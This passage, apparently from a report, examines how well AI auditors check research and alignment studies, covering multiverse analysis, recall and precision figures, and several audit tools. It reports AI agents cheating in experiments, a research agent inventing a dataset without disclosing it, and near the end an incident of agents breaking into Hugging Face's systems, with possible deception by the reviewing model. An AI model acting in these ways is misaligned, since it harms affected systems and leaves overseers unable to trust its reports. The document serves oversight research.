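Repeating the audit in separate sessions shows how much the result depends on the auditor's choices. A published figure of 70% needs explaining if 20 runs all find that between 92% and 95% of agents cheated, but not if the runs range from 60% to 95%. Each of Miao and colleagues' runs took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so 20 similar runs would cost about $34.

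Repeated runs of one model can still give a misleadingly narrow range. In a pilot by Gao and Xiao, 150 Claude agents analysed ten years of stock-market data. For market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents chose one kind of measure, and all the Opus agents chose another. All 150 agents estimated changes over time by fitting a straight-line trend, and none used the relative-change method that 58% of human teams had chosen for the same task, though the wording of the instructions may have encouraged this. It is therefore better to use several models from different companies.

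The runs must also stay isolated from each other. In early trials without isolation, Gao and Xiao's agents found and copied each other's work. Later, the agents read the five top-rated reports and revised their own. Of those that had measured trading volume in dollars, 87% switched to counting shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. The choice mattered because dollar volume had been rising by about 6% a year while share volume had been falling by about 5%. Agreement reached this way would be weak evidence of which measure is right.

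Miao and colleagues propose a number for how unusual a published result is among the acceptable analyses of the same data. They call it the m-value:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses at or below the published result) and (share at or above it)

An m-value measures how unusual an analysis is, given the data, whereas a p-value measures how surprising the data would be if there were no effect, given one analysis. If 6 of 400 acceptable analyses give a result at least as high as the published one, m is 2 × 6/400, or 0.03.

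For the immigration question, the agents' collection contained 4,392 analyses that had passed AI review. About 71% gave a negative effect, but the middle 95% of estimates ranged from strongly negative to significantly positive. That range was about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so the choice of method created more uncertainty than sampling did. Of the analyses that human teams had reported, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with about 5% expected if the teams had picked at random from the agents' collection.

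That excess is consistent with selective reporting, but human teams may also use good methods that agents rarely try. The relative-change method from the stock-market study could have looked extreme next to 150 agents that never used it. A low m-value is a reason to ask the authors about their method, but it cannot show that they chose wrongly.

### Reporting the choices that change a conclusion

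Testing many combinations of defensible choices and reporting all the results is called multiverse analysis. In the main part of their project, Gao and Xiao did this for the ten published papers, at a median cost of $56 each, and summarised the results with three figures:

- **Sign consistency** is the share of valid analyses in which the effect has the published direction.
- **The survival rate** is the share in which it also reaches p < 0.05.
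- **The invalidation rate** of a choice is the gap in survival between its best and worst options.

In one paper, the conclusion survived in 58% of analyses that used the published definition of the outcome and 2% of those that used an alternative, so the choice of definition had an invalidation rate of 56 percentage points. This is more useful to a reader than an overall survival rate because it shows which choice to argue about.

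Another paper had a sign consistency of 95% but a survival rate of 3%. The treatment applied to whole areas, but the authors calculated uncertainty as if smaller units within each area were independent. Correcting this raised the p-value of the paper's own analysis from below 0.001 to 0.15. An alignment study would have the same problem if it tested each condition on five prompts and treated 500 runs as 500 independent observations.

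A high survival rate can also mislead. In a third paper, 91 of 192 analyses supported the conclusion, but 90 of those 91 also showed an "effect" before the action that was supposed to cause it.

The results also depend on which model does the audit. When the other company's model repeated all ten assessments, its overall verdict matched the first on six papers. For one of the other four, the survival rate was 10% in the first assessment and 46% in the second, because the second model never tried controlling for a pre-treatment trend. An audit report should therefore list every choice the auditor tested, so that readers can see what is missing.

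### What authors can fairly object to

An author may reply that an alternative analysis is wrong for their study. Sometimes they will be right, since authors often know things about their data that aren't explained in the files. Gao and Xiao kept the ten papers anonymous and recommend letting authors inspect an assessment, correct errors and respond before anyone publishes it.

Authors can also object to the survival rate itself. A small study may have a low rate only because it has too little data to reach significance reliably under any method. The rate also counts every combination equally, so an auditor could make a sound result look fragile by adding 50 variations of one unfavourable method. Rating the options before calculating any results limits this, but someone still has to decide which variations count as separate options.

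These assessments may treat authors unfairly. Statistical standards change, so a method that was normal when a paper appeared may look poor today. Authors may leave a choice unexplained because space was short or a reviewer asked for the change, so silence is not evidence of misconduct. It is also unknown how often these assessments raise false alarms, because ten papers are too few to tell.

In five of the ten papers, the data did not support a specific assurance made in the text. One paper reported that calculating uncertainty at the level of the treatment did not change its results, but every headline result lost significance when Gao and Xiao's agents did so. An author can't dismiss that as a difference of opinion. But when authors had explained an important choice in the paper, the assessment often supported it.

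When both analyses are defensible, the audit should report both and give the authors' reasons for theirs. For the invented experiment, it could report that the warning reduced cheating from 32% to 19% if agents that stopped count as honest, and from 34% to 27% if they are left out, a difference that is no longer significant. It could add that the plan did not specify which analysis to use.

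## How many errors AI auditors find

To measure how many errors an auditor finds, someone has to know how many there are, and for ordinary published work nobody does. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), experts examined 316 mistakes that an AI checker had flagged in published AI papers and confirmed 263 of them. That count reveals nothing about the mistakes the checker missed. Researchers therefore often plant errors in work they believe to be sound, run the auditor and calculate

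recall = planted errors flagged / errors planted

Running the auditor on untouched copies gives the false-positive rate, the share of sound items it wrongly flags. Recall means little without this rate, because an auditor that flagged everything would have 100% recall.

### Planted and natural errors

Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. People tend to plant the kinds of error they can describe in a sentence, and one odd value stands out in an otherwise clean file. Dong ran the same auditor on both kinds. It flagged 90 of 92 programs with a planted fault, but only 33 of 110 programs in which a language model had made its own mistakes. It had also flagged 11 of the 92 before the faults were added. The two sets came from different programming problems, and another model could tell planted faults from natural ones in 96.7% of the cases it answered, using a feature Dong did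 not identify. Part of the gap may therefore come from differences between the problems or from traces of the planting.

Planted errors can also be harder to find than accidental ones. A typing error in a report usually leaves the right number in the log, where an auditor can see it, but someone who plants a wrong number can also change the log to match.

Tests on natural errors can include only errors that somebody has already found. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) collected 91 errors from 83 published papers, all serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction, and the best model at the time found 21.1% of them. Nguyen and Bagci's test of their audit agents on 16 errors has the same limitation.

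### Eight readings of the same program

Dong tested CrossAudit, a tool in which one company's model reads the work of another company's model and grades each problem it finds as blocking or advisory. An item counts as flagged if it has at least one blocking problem. The main auditor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, read the files but did not run them, so it lacked one of the main abilities of a blinded AI auditor.

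For the first study, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote Python functions for 540 short programming problems, twice. Dong discarded every function that failed the tests Haiku had been shown, then ran a larger, hidden set of tests on the rest. The 110 functions that failed counted as defective, and Dong drew the correct set of 150 from those that passed. The defects were mistakes Haiku made naturally, and the first tests had already removed the most obvious ones.

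A single reading flagged 10.7% of the defective functions. Dong repeated the reading in separate calls and took the union, which counts a defect as caught if at least one reading flags it. If the auditor reads an item N times and flags it in f of them, the chance that K of those readings, picked at random, include a flag is

1 − C(N − f, K) / C(N, K)

where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K readings from N. The average over all defective items is the union recall at K readings. A defect flagged in one reading out of eight, for example, counts as an eighth of a catch at K = 1, half a catch at K = 4 and a full catch at K = 8.

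Together, eight readings caught 30.0% of the defects (95% interval 20% to 41%). They also flagged 16.0% of the correct functions. Of the 33 defects caught, 17 were flagged in only one reading, so a single audit would probably have missed most of those. The eighth reading still added almost two percentage points to the share caught, and further readings would presumably have found more.

Repeated readings help only to a limited extent, because this auditor finds some defects fairly easily and hardly ever finds others. Eight readings together caught about 30% of the defects. They would have caught about 60% if every reading had the same independent 10.7% chance of catching each defect.

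| Arrangement | Defective functions flagged | Correct functions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 10.7% | about 4.5% |
| Eight readings | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Eight readings with one added instruction | 60.9% | 36.7% |
| Twenty readings by three models | 48.2% | 36.0% |

Adding an instruction to find what the visible tests do not cover doubled the auditor's recall but more than doubled its flags on correct code. Taking the union of flags from several readings always risks flagging more correct code, because another reading can add flags but never remove any.

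A person or another agent therefore has to remove the false flags afterwards. When OpenAI checked the tasks in a coding benchmark, agents audited each suspect task several times independently, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final judgment. *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman* (Cowen, 2026) describes an AI audit of 138 economics papers in which two models from different companies audited each paper without seeing each other's work. A third agent then tried to refute every problem they reported and looked for others they had missed. The audit lists 2,035 problems, but nobody can calculate its recall without a known set of errors.

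Even Dong's 30% may be too high, because a flag counts whether or not the reason given for it is right. In the one reading for which Dong checked the reasons, the auditor flagged nine of the 110 defective functions but described the actual failure in only five to seven. Flags on correct functions were also hard to judge. In a fresh set of eight readings, the auditor flagged 20 of the 150. Dong tried to run each one on the inputs the auditor had complained about and compare its output with that of the benchmark's own solution. Two gave different answers, nine gave the same answers, and for the other nine the complaint contained no usable input.

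### Errors against a rule that nobody wrote down

In twenty readings, three models failed to flag 57 of the 110 defects. Two model raters agreed that in 44 of these, the problem description did not specify which answer would pass the hidden tests. The raters were not fully independent, since one was the agent that had run the study and the other was one of the three auditors.

For 32 of these defects, Dong then had a model add one rule to the description. The model could see the failing inputs but not the expected answers. With the added rule, the auditor identified the failure in nine cases, compared with none under the original description and none when the added text was a placebo of the same length. In the other 23 cases, the added rule contradicted the hidden tests. The nine successes came from only five programming problems, and a test that allows for this gives p = 0.06, so the result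 is suggestive at best.

It does suggest that a vague plan, such as the invented one that never defined "incomplete" runs, also leaves the auditor with no standard for calling anything an error.

An auditor's prompt also needs to specify exactly what to audit. In Dong's second study, on scientific code, each program solved one step of a larger research problem. When the prompt gave the whole problem as the task, eight readings flagged 87.7% of defective programs and 68.7% of correct ones. Some of the complaints about correct programs were that they did not solve the whole problem, which was true. When the prompt named only the relevant step, the rates fell to 72.8% and 36.0%. The benchmark contains contradictory instructions and tests that reject correct solutions, so some of the remaining flags may also have been right.

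### When every file has the same wrong number

Dong's third study is closer to an audit of research results. Dong took 74 correct scientific programs and built a small package around each, with the inputs, a run log, a results file and a short report that linked every number to its source. Each package also had a matching faulty version.

In 49 of the faulty packages, the files did not match. For example, the report might have a flipped sign or two digits in the wrong order. In the other 25, which Dong calls fabrications, the log, the results and the report all had the same wrong number, which was either a thousand times too large or 5% off.

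Fixed checks, written as ordinary code, traced each reported number back to its source. They flagged all 49 inconsistent packages but none of the 25 fabrications or 74 clean packages. GPT-5.6 Terra, in four readings, flagged 23 of the 25 fabrications. It gave a sound reason for 21 of them, usually after working out the result from the program and its inputs. In one package, for example, it calculated that a measure of the difference between two small distributions should be 1, where the report had 1,000. Its calculations for the other two were wrong, so it flagged them by luck. Its performance on the 49 inconsistent packages is less informative because its prompt already contained the results of the fixed checks.

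Rerunning the programs also worked well, exposing 70 of the 74 faults. In the other four, the correct output was close to zero, and the comparison used a default tolerance that was larger than the error. A blinded auditor that can execute code should be able to do at least this much where the computation is repeatable. It often can't be repeated when it was a conversation with a model that the developer has since withdrawn. An invented log that matches the results file could then pass every mechanical check, and the auditor may only be able to read the log for signs that it is implausible.

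GPT-5.6 Terra also flagged 12 of the 74 clean packages. Dong read each flag and found that eight were correct. Seven of the packages stated that the program had run on the inputs in a particular file, but the benchmark had supplied them another way. Others had the wrong unit label. Dong had accidentally introduced these faults while building the packages. The other four flags were based on bad arithmetic or, in one case, a syntax error that did not exist. Scoring the auditor without reading the flags would have produced a count of 12 false positives instead of four.

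### Why reading and computing find different faults

The fourth study used tables of physical data on concrete, aircraft noise, a power plant and superconductors. Dong drew 280 samples of 120 rows, each with a card that explained the columns and their units. Of these, 140 were clean and the other 140 each had one of seven faults, with 20 samples of each. Before building any samples, Dong used the cards to write a validator, a program that checks for values outside the stated ranges, repeated rows and similar problems.

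| | Faulty tables flagged (of 140) | Clean tables flagged (of 140) |
|---|---|---|
| Validator | 92 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, four readings | 65 | 4 |
| Either one | 112 | 4 |

The validator was certain to catch four of the faults because Dong had written a rule for each: negative values in a column that can't have them, duplicated rows, placeholder values of −999, and measurements rounded to whole numbers. These faults account for 80 of its 92 catches. The other 12 came from the 40 tables with mixed units or swapped columns, which it could detect only if the fault happened to break one of its rules.

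The model caught 18 of the 28 such tables that the validator missed, and gave the right reason. In one, whose card described the radii of the atoms in a superconductor, Dong had converted an average radius from picometres to ångströms. The model flagged it because three atoms with radii spanning 135 picometres cannot have an average radius of 1.6 picometres. The model could use general facts about atoms, but the validator had no rule connecting the two columns, and Dong would have had to think of that particular problem in advance to write one.

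GPT-5.6 Terra flagged none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows. A program can find duplicates with one command, but finding them by reading means comparing every pair of rows, which is 7,140 comparisons for a table of 120 rows. Claude Haiku, which Dong also tried as an auditor, flagged 67 of the 140 clean tables. In at least 48 of those cases it made a claim that the file plainly contradicts, such as giving the wrong number of rows or saying that a column was missing. Terra flagged clean tables four times, each time asking for fuller descriptions of the columns in the same dataset.

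Both methods missed the error in all 20 tables where Dong had shuffled the values of the main outcome among 30% of the rows. Shuffling changes how the outcome relates to the other columns but leaves the same set of values in its own column, so no single cell looks wrong and no range check fails. An auditor could look for this error by predicting the outcome from the other columns and examining the rows that fit badly, but neither the validator nor the model did so.

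A similar fault could easily occur in an alignment study if someone merged a table of labels with a table of agents in the wrong order. Suppose cheating is 50 percentage points more common in one of two equal groups. If the merge shuffled the labels of a random 30% of the agents, the gap would shrink to about 35 points, but the total number of cheats would still be right. An auditor with the transcripts could find the problem by checking a few dozen labels against the agents' submissions.

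A model could read all of Dong's tables and programs, but the logs of the 20,111 agents in Vaid's experiments are too long for that. An auditor would have to analyse most of them with code and read only a sample.

### CRED and the rise to 99%

AI auditors have achieved much higher recall in economics. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, describe a project that used AI to generate 1,000 papers on the effects of taxes, laws and other policies. Checking them all by hand would have cost too much, so they needed an automated verifier. To test it, they built a benchmark called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects).

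CRED's codebook classifies the errors that a policy evaluation can contain. It deals with claims that are either true or false. For example, if a paper reports that a particular kind of regression on downloaded census data found a significant effect of 15 percentage points, a verifier can in principle check the data source, the method, the estimate and its p-value. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott expect to revise the codebook and do not claim that it covers every error.

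In papers with a single planted error, the first reasoning models, about eighteen months before the study, found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July 2026 OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest price for finding half of the errors fell about 90-fold in a year. Combinations of mostly open-weight models were especially good value, which makes it affordable to check a paper repeatedly.

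Recall falls when a paper contains more than one error, possibly because a verifier stops searching once it has something to report. The drop matters because papers with exactly one error are probably unusual. In *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, Cowen (2026) quotes an article in *The Economist* reporting that the AI verifier found errors in all 1,000 generated papers and at least one severe error in 842. Those are counts of flags, so they cannot confirm the 99%, but they suggest that the verifier was mostly checking papers with more than one error, where its recall is lower. The verifiers' confidence scores were also too unreliable to use for deciding which papers a person could safely skip.

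Dong's 30% and CRED's 99% measure different abilities. CRED's errors belong to classes in a codebook, whereas Dong's auditor had to find whatever was wrong. One set of tests had already missed the defects in Dong's study, and many of those defects broke no written rule. Dong's auditor also flagged 16% of correct programs. The 99% has no matching figure for false alarms, because Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision for an earlier model, Codex 5.5.

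The choice of auditor probably explains little of the gap. Dong also tried GPT-6 Astra, a newer model than the one that scored 99% on CRED. Over four readings, it caught 32.7% of the defective functions and flagged 10.7% of the correct ones.

The share of errors that AI auditors find in alignment studies is unknown, both for errors in reported numbers and for faults in code. A typical study has numbers that an auditor can recalculate, as in CRED, and code with subtle faults, as in Dong's first study. An audit might therefore catch nearly all the errors in the numbers and miss most of the faults in the code.

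### What logs and code add

CRED's verifiers check papers, but a paper may contain no sign of how its results went wrong. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much the underlying records help. They studied research projects that two AI systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, had carried out from start to finish, and looked for four faults:

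- choosing easy benchmarks to make a method look good
- data leakage, where a model trains on its own test data
- reporting misleading measures of success
- post-hoc selection, where the system tries several versions on the test data and reports the one that did best.

For each fault, the researchers assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. Some faults were rare in the real projects, so they planted these by editing the code and changing the logs to match. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then checked projects for the fault, first using the paper alone and then using the paper, logs and code.

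| Fault | Recall, paper only | False positives, paper only | Recall, with logs and code | False positives, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misleading measures | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

With the paper alone, the model flagged faulty and sound projects almost equally often, so it was close to guessing. Adding the logs and code raised its accuracy from 51% to 74%. Since the model always received the two together, the comparison cannot separate their contributions.

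These results are from 2025 and used a model that is now old. Current models would probably do better with the same records, but they may not do much better with the paper alone. If a system tried five methods on the test data and its paper describes only the best one, a more capable reader still can't learn about the other four. Luo and colleagues found similar omissions about datasets. Agent Laboratory tested its method on only part of the data it had been given in one run and invented a dataset to save time in another, and neither paper disclosed this.

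A blinded auditor has the logs from the start, so it could list every version the researchers ran. To recognise post-hoc selection, it must also know which version they reported, which it learns only in the second stage of the audit, after unsealing. It must also wait until then to search for data leakage if the evidence is in the researchers' own code.

### Blind spots shared by author and auditor

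Bronder's warning that auditors from one model family may overlook the same things also applies when one model audits another's analysis. Even models from different companies may have been trained on much of the same text. CrossAudit will not run if the user names the same company for author and auditor, which is meant to reduce the risk.

Dong's results could support that rule. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced GPT-5.6 Terra as the auditor of functions written by Claude Haiku, the number of defects caught in eight readings fell from 33 to four. Shared blind spots could explain the drop, but Dong gives other possible explanations.

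Sonnet called problems blocking much less often than GPT-5.6 Terra did, and flagged only five of the 150 correct functions, against 24 for GPT-5.6 Terra. When advisory findings are counted as well, Sonnet flagged more functions than GPT-5.6 Terra. It flagged 59.1% of the defective functions and 34.0% of the correct ones, compared with 34.5% and 19.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Sonnet's findings on the defective functions may not have been about the real defect.

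The two models also ran with different settings. Sonnet's temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, was zero, so its eight readings were nearly identical and the later ones added little. GPT-5.6 Terra's readings varied. The gap between the two models grew from 10 percentage points after one reading to 26 after eight.

Another difficulty is that a Claude model wrote every function. Sonnet might have missed just as many defects in code by an OpenAI model, which would make it a stricter judge of what to block, or a weaker auditor, but not one with a special blindness to Claude's mistakes. Separating these possibilities requires authors and auditors from both companies. If R(A, B) is the recall of company A's auditor on work by company B's model, then

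shared-blindness penalty = ½ × [R(A, B) − R(A, A) + R(B, A) − R(B, B)]

Suppose that company A's auditor catches 60% of the errors in company B's work and 50% in A's, while B's auditor catches 40% in A's work and 30% in B's. Each auditor's catch rate is 10 percentage points lower on its own company's work, so the average penalty is 10 points. This average isn't affected by A's auditor being better overall, or by any general difference in how hard the two companies' errors are to find. The result would mean little unless the auditors had the same settings and similar false-positive rates.

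OpenAI's work on AI code review offers a hint of a related problem. As the reviewer's thinking budget shrank, its recall of known bugs fell faster on code written by a model than on code written by people. Models' mistakes may look more plausible to other models, or the bugs in the two sets may have differed. The test included only problems that people had already identified, so it could not measure errors that people and models both miss.

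A reviewer model from another company can still miss mistakes. A Claude agent designed and ran Dong's studies under Dong's direction, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed the reports. In one study, the agent showed the auditor the wrong program for 384 readings. The automatic checks passed because they tested only whether the program was the same in every condition, and GPT-6 Astra missed the error too. The Claude agent eventually found the mistake while reading a rating sheet, when it noticed a program returning exactly the answer that its tests were supposed to have rejected.

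Shared blind spots also distort estimates of how many errors remain. If two auditors work independently, a standard estimate of the total is

total errors ≈ (errors found by the first × errors found by the second) / errors found by both

Suppose a study contains 60 errors, 20 of which neither auditor can detect. If each auditor finds 20 of the other 40, with about 10 in common, the formula gives an estimated total of 40. Together the auditors have found 30 different errors, so the estimate implies that 10 remain, when 30 actually do.

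## The auditor's false positives

That estimate also assumes that everything the two auditors flagged is a real error, but some flags are false alarms. Even a careful auditor can flag more correct items than real errors, because most of the items it checks are correct.

Let b be the base rate, which is the share of items that really are faulty. Let r be the auditor's recall and f its false-positive rate. Among N items, bN are faulty, and the auditor flags brN of them. The other (1 − b)N are sound, and it wrongly flags (1 − b)fN of those. Precision is the number of real errors flagged divided by the total number of flags, so N cancels out:

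precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

If 4% of the numbers in a set of studies are wrong, 1,000 numbers would include 40 errors. An auditor with a recall of 46.4% and a false-positive rate of 2.9% would flag about 19 of those errors and about 28 correct numbers, for a precision of 40%. With a recall of 30% and a false-positive rate of 16%, it would flag 12 errors and about 154 correct numbers, for a precision of about 7%.

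These inputs come from different settings and only illustrate the arithmetic. The first pair of rates matches Dong's test on tables of physical data, and the second matches the eight readings of short Python functions. The 4% is close to the share of numbers in AI-written papers that both of Nguyen and Bagci's model auditors judged wrong. Nobody has measured all three quantities for one set of alignment studies.

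The same formula can be written as odds:

real flags / false flags = [b / (1 − b)] × [r / f]

With a base rate of 4%, the first fraction is 1/24, so the auditor must be more than 24 times as likely to flag a faulty item as a sound one for most of its flags to be right. In the first example it is 16 times as likely, and in the second less than twice. Even if the second auditor caught every error, its precision would be only 21%. Dong cites a test by Chelate and Heuer (2026) in which language models caught almost every flaw planted in statistical scripts but also flagged 17% to 50% of the correct scripts. With a base rate of 4%, a reviewer like that would have a precision of roughly 8% to 20%.

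Many benchmarks avoid the problem by making half of their items faulty, as Luo and colleagues did. On such a set, the two auditors above would have precisions of 94% and 65%. Precision measured on a balanced test is therefore a poor guide to precision in ordinary work, where errors are rarer.

False flags add up over a long paper, as mismatches did in Schwartz and colleagues' economics articles. At a false-positive rate of 2.9%, a paper with 300 correct numbers would get almost nine false flags on average.

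### How a flag goes wrong

The evidence needed to resolve a false alarm depends on what caused it. The examples here are from an imaginary audit of an experiment like Vaid's.

| False alarm | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Misread code | The auditor reports that a script drops failed runs, but the script never reaches that line | Running the script and counting the rows |
| Wrong calculation | It divides the number of cheats by the wrong total | Recalculating from the table of runs |
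| Missing context | It calls five missing runs selective dropping, but a log it never received shows that they crashed | The missing log |
| Defensible choice called an error | It objects that the authors counted agents that stopped as honest | The wording of the plan, and both results |
| Trivial point called major | It gives a top severity rating to 93.6% misprinted as 93% | Checking whether any conclusion changes |

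Some misreadings come from a poor grasp of the subject. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* reports that experts who reviewed the output of the best models of 2025 found mistakes that resembled students' misconceptions. A person who knows the field can often quickly dismiss a flag based on such a mistake, but a second model with the same misconception may confirm it.

Released files often lack the context an auditor needs. *Beyond the Text* (2026) examined 188 repositories produced by AI research agents and found that 92 did not contain enough evidence for a reliable check. In 79 of these, a dataset or a trained model was unavailable. An auditor that treats every result it cannot trace as unsupported would flag each of them. It needs a third verdict, "could not check", so readers do not mistake a gap in the files for an error in the study.

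False positives are hardest to rule out when the auditor flags a defensible choice as an error, because two valid analyses of the same data can disagree and there will be arguments for both.

Whether a reported error is real and how serious it is are separate judgements. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) reports a search for counterexamples in 656 mathematics papers posted before August 2026. The AI reported a counterexample in 64% of the papers. In 28% of the papers, the problem was only a literal gap in a statement whose intent was clear, and in 30% it was an error with a simple repair. Only 6% had a central claim that needed reworking. An accurate headline could report either counterexamples in about two-thirds of papers or serious problems in about one in 17.

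### When the clean item is faulty

An apparent false alarm can also be a real error that the people who built the test missed. In Dong's third study, for example, most of the flags on supposedly clean packages turned out to be correct.

Sous (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, describes the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists re-examined answers by AI models that six physics benchmarks had marked wrong. In most of the cases they checked, the fault lay with the reference solution, the automatic grader or an ambiguous question. After the physicists had corrected the solutions and repaired or removed flawed questions, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one benchmark rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. (Removing questions also changes the test, so the two scores do not cover quite the same material.)

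Hidden errors in the clean set raise an auditor's apparent false-positive rate, and the effect is larger for auditors that catch more errors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 items labelled clean are actually faulty. An auditor with a recall of 46.4% and a true false-positive rate of 1% would flag about nine of the faulty items and ten sound ones. Anyone who trusted the labels would count 19 false alarms, almost twice the real number. An auditor with perfect recall and the same true false-positive rate would appear to have raised about 30.

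Two benchmarks for finding mismatches between papers and their code leave doubtful flags out of the score. *SciCoQA* (2026) reports only recall, because a flag that matches nothing in its answer key may still be valid. *Dude* (2026) uses the same data and counts valid but unlisted mismatches as neither true nor false positives. Leaving these flags out is fairer to the auditor than counting them as false positives, but someone still has to check them to find out how many are valid.

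The choice of answer key probably explains part of the wide spread in published precision. No model exceeded 6.1% in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, whereas the checker in *To Err Is Human* achieved 83.2%. The first benchmark's key contained only errors serious enough to have prompted a correction or retraction, so any other real mistake a model flagged would count as a false alarm. In *To Err Is Human*, experts judged each flag on its merits, and the checker looked only for objective mistakes, ignoring matters such as novelty and clarity. The checker also used a newer model, which may explain some of the difference.

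### AuditOwl's 609 discrepancies

The most encouraging evidence on false alarms comes from AuditOwl, an AI system that checks whether the code behind a machine-learning paper supports its claims. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues ran it on 100 randomly chosen empirical papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference (*Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*). It retrieved code for 87 of them and reported 609 discrepancies, with a median of seven per paper. It rated 388 of the discrepancies as high or medium severity.

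Eleven machine-learning researchers then evaluated 120 of the findings, which covered 30 papers. They judged two findings incorrect (1.7%) and ten trivial, for a combined 10.0%. With only two incorrect findings, the true share of incorrect findings could plausibly be from 0.2% to 6%, and the range is probably wider because several findings came from each paper. The researchers could also have accepted a plausible but wrong finding about code they did not know well.

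The 1.7% is a share of AuditOwl's flags, so it corresponds to a precision of about 98%. It is not a false-positive rate, which would require a count of all the sound items AuditOwl checked. The precision is much higher than the 40% in the first example partly because discrepancies between papers and code are common, which makes any given flag more likely to be correct. For just 8% of the papers, AuditOwl found the code that produced every result it traced. Most of its findings concerned incomplete code or a mismatch between the paper's description and the code.

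AuditOwl also checks its own findings. A first agent reads the paper and the repository and lists the discrepancies. A second, independent pass then tries to knock each one down, and the system reports only what survives. If this pass keeps a share k of the real flags and a share u of the false ones, then

precision after the second pass = brk / (brk + (1 − b)fu)

Suppose the second pass removes 80% of the false flags and 10% of the real ones. In the first example, precision would rise from 40% to 75%, while recall would fall from 46% to 42%. The higher precision is worth the lost recall if people have to read every flag. The gain would be smaller if both passes made the same mistakes, because the second would then keep many of the false flags.

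*RepoAudit* (Guo, 2025), an earlier tool for finding software bugs, used a similar method. An agent traces how data move through a program, then a validator checks the traced path and whether the conditions for the bug could all hold at once. The tool found 40 real bugs in 15 projects with 78% precision, which implies 11 false alarms.

AuditOwl's precision probably would not carry over to a blinded audit. It looked for mismatches between papers and their code, so it had to see the papers' claims, which makes its job closer to the second stage of an audit, after unsealing. A mismatch between a paper's stated method and its code is harder to dispute than a difference between a blinded auditor's numbers and the published ones, which can result from a defensible choice.

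### 872 errors in astrophysics

In November 2026, Casey Handmer publicised a much larger project that used Claude Opus 5.5 to look for mistakes in published physics papers. According to the announcement, the project had indexed about 150,000 papers, audited 50,000 and found nearly 1,000 major errors, most of them still uncorrected. The project's website listed 872.

Durrett (2026), in *In defense of astrophysics*, points out that most of the 50,000 papers received only a shallow screening for problems such as plagiarism, retractions and text written by chatbots, which found very little. The 872 errors came from a detailed check of 659 papers, the 200 most cited and 459 that the project added later, or about 1.3 major errors per paper.

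Durrett is a computer scientist who works with astronomers, and one of them, the computational astrophysicist Paul Torrey, looked at a few of the flags on papers he knew. The first flag on the list concerned a 2015 paper that used simulations to study how galaxies' chemical make-up relates to their mass. According to the AI, the simulations agreed with observations only because the paper mixed different calibrations, ways of converting measured light into chemical abundances. Durrett notes that Torrey co-wrote one of the papers that criticise the 2015 paper's claim of a match. Torrey still thought the claim was supported by evidence, if perhaps generous, and did not consider it even a moderate error. The AI's "correct" version was barely readable and leaned heavily on one calibration, although astronomers generally avoid relying on any single one.

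The AI classified a disagreement about emphasis as a major error, and it lacked the context to see why its own correction was worse. Durrett complains that the project ended up "spending human time fixing AI's errors, not the other way around."

The rebuttal is good evidence that the list contains false alarms, but it doesn't establish how many, because Torrey examined only a few items and chose them because he knew the papers. Experts could estimate the list's precision to within about ten percentage points by judging a random sample of 100 flags. Neither the project nor its critics appear to have published such a sample. Handmer does not appear to have replied to Durrett.

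AuditOwl's findings were also easier to check. Each cited specific places in the code and the paper, and about half included a check that a person could run. A simulation can match observations more or less closely, so an auditor that must answer yes or no will sometimes call a reasonable description false.

### Investigators who had to trust their agents

Alignment audits will often involve far more text than a paper and its code. An investigation in August 2026 showed what can go wrong when AI agents read that much. The previous month, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research is an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026)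 describe their findings and how far they trust them in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

Like a blinded auditor, the investigators had raw records and no answer to compare their results with. The records included about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed teams of other agents. The work used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, and the agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

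Some of that analysis was wrong. An agent making an early draft of a figure missed a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another agent made up differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for one kind of behaviour found 96 transcripts but missed several cases the investigators knew about. Another search returned ten hits, some of them false.

The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent summarised a plainly malicious and deceptive action without making clear that it was either. This kind of mistake is hard to catch because every statement in the summary can be true. The investigators worried that their anecdotes might present the agents' reasoning too charitably, or exaggerate how impressive and coordinated the agents were. They also could not rule out deliberate deception, since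 GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in the incident.

Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But no human team could have read that much in six days, and the investigators say the work would have been infeasible without AI. Changing the prompts helped somewhat.

Two simple rules could catch some of these mistakes. The auditor could report how many transcripts it opened, so that anyone could compare the number with the total, and it could quote the lines behind every difference it claims. Neither rule would correct a slanted summary, because that requires somebody to read a sample of the original transcripts.

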